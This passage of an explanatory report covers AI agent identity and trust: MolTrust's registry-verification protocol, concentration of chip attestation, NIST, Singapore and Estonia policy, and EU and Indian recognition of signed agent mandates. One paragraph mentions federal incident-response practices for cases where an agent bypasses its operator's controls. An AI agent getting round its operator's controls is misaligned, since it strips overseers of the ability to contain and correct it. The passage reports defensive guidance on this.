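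Catalini and colleagues conclude that such records have "strong natural monopoly characteristics". Companies would keep their records private to protect their advantage, so others would repeat mistakes already discovered. They want governments to fund public collections of failures and outcomes, and to require common formats for audits and incidents in critical sectors. They also recommend open blockchains for payments between agents, so that a few companies can't control the ledgers. Catalini co-founded Lightspark, which builds payment services on Bitcoin, so he has an interest in that last proposal.

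The argument is theoretical and includes no measurement of χ. If most of the benefit came from the first few thousand cases, several services could reach that size and compete. Old cases may also lose value as fraudsters change their methods. Portable records would also help competition, since the supplier could take its own signed receipts to a competing service. But it couldn't take the records of other companies' disputes, which make the established service better at judging new cases. So the argument is more persuasive for reputation scores, insurance and dispute settlement than for issuing identities.

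Attestation is already concentrated, for a different reason. It depends mostly on keys certified by four American companies (AMD, Intel, Nvidia and AWS). A host that loses confidence in its chip maker has to buy or rent different machines, while a website can get a certificate from another issuer the same day. A chip maker can also retire its attestation service. Intel closed an older one in April 2025, and software that depended on it had to move to a newer method.

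### MolTrust's proposal for its own registry

Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation runs MolTrust's registry and therefore decides what goes into it. He rejects handing control to a person, a single blockchain or another company, because each could fail or come under pressure.

His remedy, the Combined Evidence Protocol, is a public test of whether enough independent organisations rely on the registry's rules. For the full network, the test has five conditions:

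1. At least 31 days have passed since MolTrust fixed and published the thresholds, and no qualified participant has objected.
2. At least 101 qualified organisations rely on the rules.
3. These organisations form at least four independent groups.
4. No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
5. No group has more than 33%.

MolTrust would publish the data on permanent storage and record a hash of the data on several blockchains. Anyone could then repeat the calculation instead of trusting MolTrust's arithmetic. To comply with privacy law, it would publish coded identifiers and destroy the key if an organisation had a right to erasure.

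The test groups organisations by who endorses them, not by how they describe themselves. It puts two organisations in the same group if their endorsers overlap by more than 0.8. This makes it harder to pass off 100 fake companies as independent, but the 0.8 threshold looks lenient. If two companies had ten endorsers between them and shared seven, their overlap would be 0.7 and they could still count as separate.

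A more basic weakness is that repeating a calculation does not show whether the data are complete. If MolTrust left a critic out of the list of qualified organisations, everyone who repeated the calculation would get the same wrong answer. The trust scores and the filter for fake participants also come from MolTrust's own methods. The five conditions measure how widely organisations rely on the rules, so they would not show the supplier whether MolTrust had applied those rules fairly when it rejected the supplier's agent. To check that, the supplier would need the signed decision and all the evidence behind it.

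The proposal was also far from operating when Kroehl described it in June 2026. MolTrust had set the thresholds but had not yet recorded them on several blockchains, and it still had to build a registry of the organisations that rely on it. The existing registry held only dozens of agents. At first, only organisations that had signed data-processing agreements would repeat the calculation. Kroehl plans to replace these agreements with zero-knowledge proofs later.

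### What public bodies have done

By December 2026, public bodies had produced much guidance on agent identity but little law specific to it. The most active has been NIST, the US standards agency, which argued in August that agent identity should build on the standards that people and software already use, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. It warned against shared passwords, long-lived access keys and asking people for approval so often that they stop paying attention. In September NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software into an account.

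*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's ten principles for agents. They followed a concept paper that drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Agents should not be able to alter the record of what they did. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

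NIST, together with the NSA and CISA, has also issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which an agent bypasses its operator's controls. They include confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. The practices cover incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models, not disputes between companies.

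Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance, although Kroehl describes it as requiring a verifiable identity for each agent and a record of who authorised its actions.

Estonia has proposed official identity codes for agents, an idea Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved in June. A code could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing documents or spending up to a set amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*. Bug's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* reports that an agent can't currently sign or identify itself legally, so it has to borrow a person's entire digital identity. Michal gave no start date and did not explain who would be liable for an agent's mistakes. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account of the plan, says it would extend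 Estonia's existing system for acting on someone else's behalf, and rejects the claim in some headlines that Estonia would give agents legal rights.

| Measure | Status | Legal effect abroad |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's principles and practices | Voluntary guidance | None |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | None |
| Estonia's agent codes | A plan | None yet |
| EU digital identity law | In force | Recognition across the EU; elsewhere it depends on local law or an agreement |

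Only EU law gives a proof definite legal effect in another country. Under the eIDAS Regulation, member states must recognise each other's "qualified" electronic signatures and seals, which meet the regulation's strictest requirements. Signatures belong to people and seals to organisations, so an agent can't hold either in its own name. But the pump manufacturer could put its qualified seal on the agent's mandate. If a French supplier relied on the mandate, a French court would presume that the text was intact and came from the manufacturer.

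The Indian supplier would not get the same automatic recognition. India's Information Technology Act recognises electronic signatures from issuers that India has licensed, and lets the authorities approve foreign issuers. eIDAS similarly recognises services from outside the EU only under a formal decision or agreement, and none appears to cover India. The manufacturer's signed mandate could still be useful evidence in an Indian court, but the supplier might have to prove more about who issued it and how.

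The two companies can reduce this uncertainty in their contract. They could list the keys whose signatures bind each side, agree on how to revoke them, and name an arbitrator. If the manufacturer then refused to pay for an order that its agent had validly signed, the arbitrator could rely on the signed record. German courts would generally enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958, which both Germany and India have joined.
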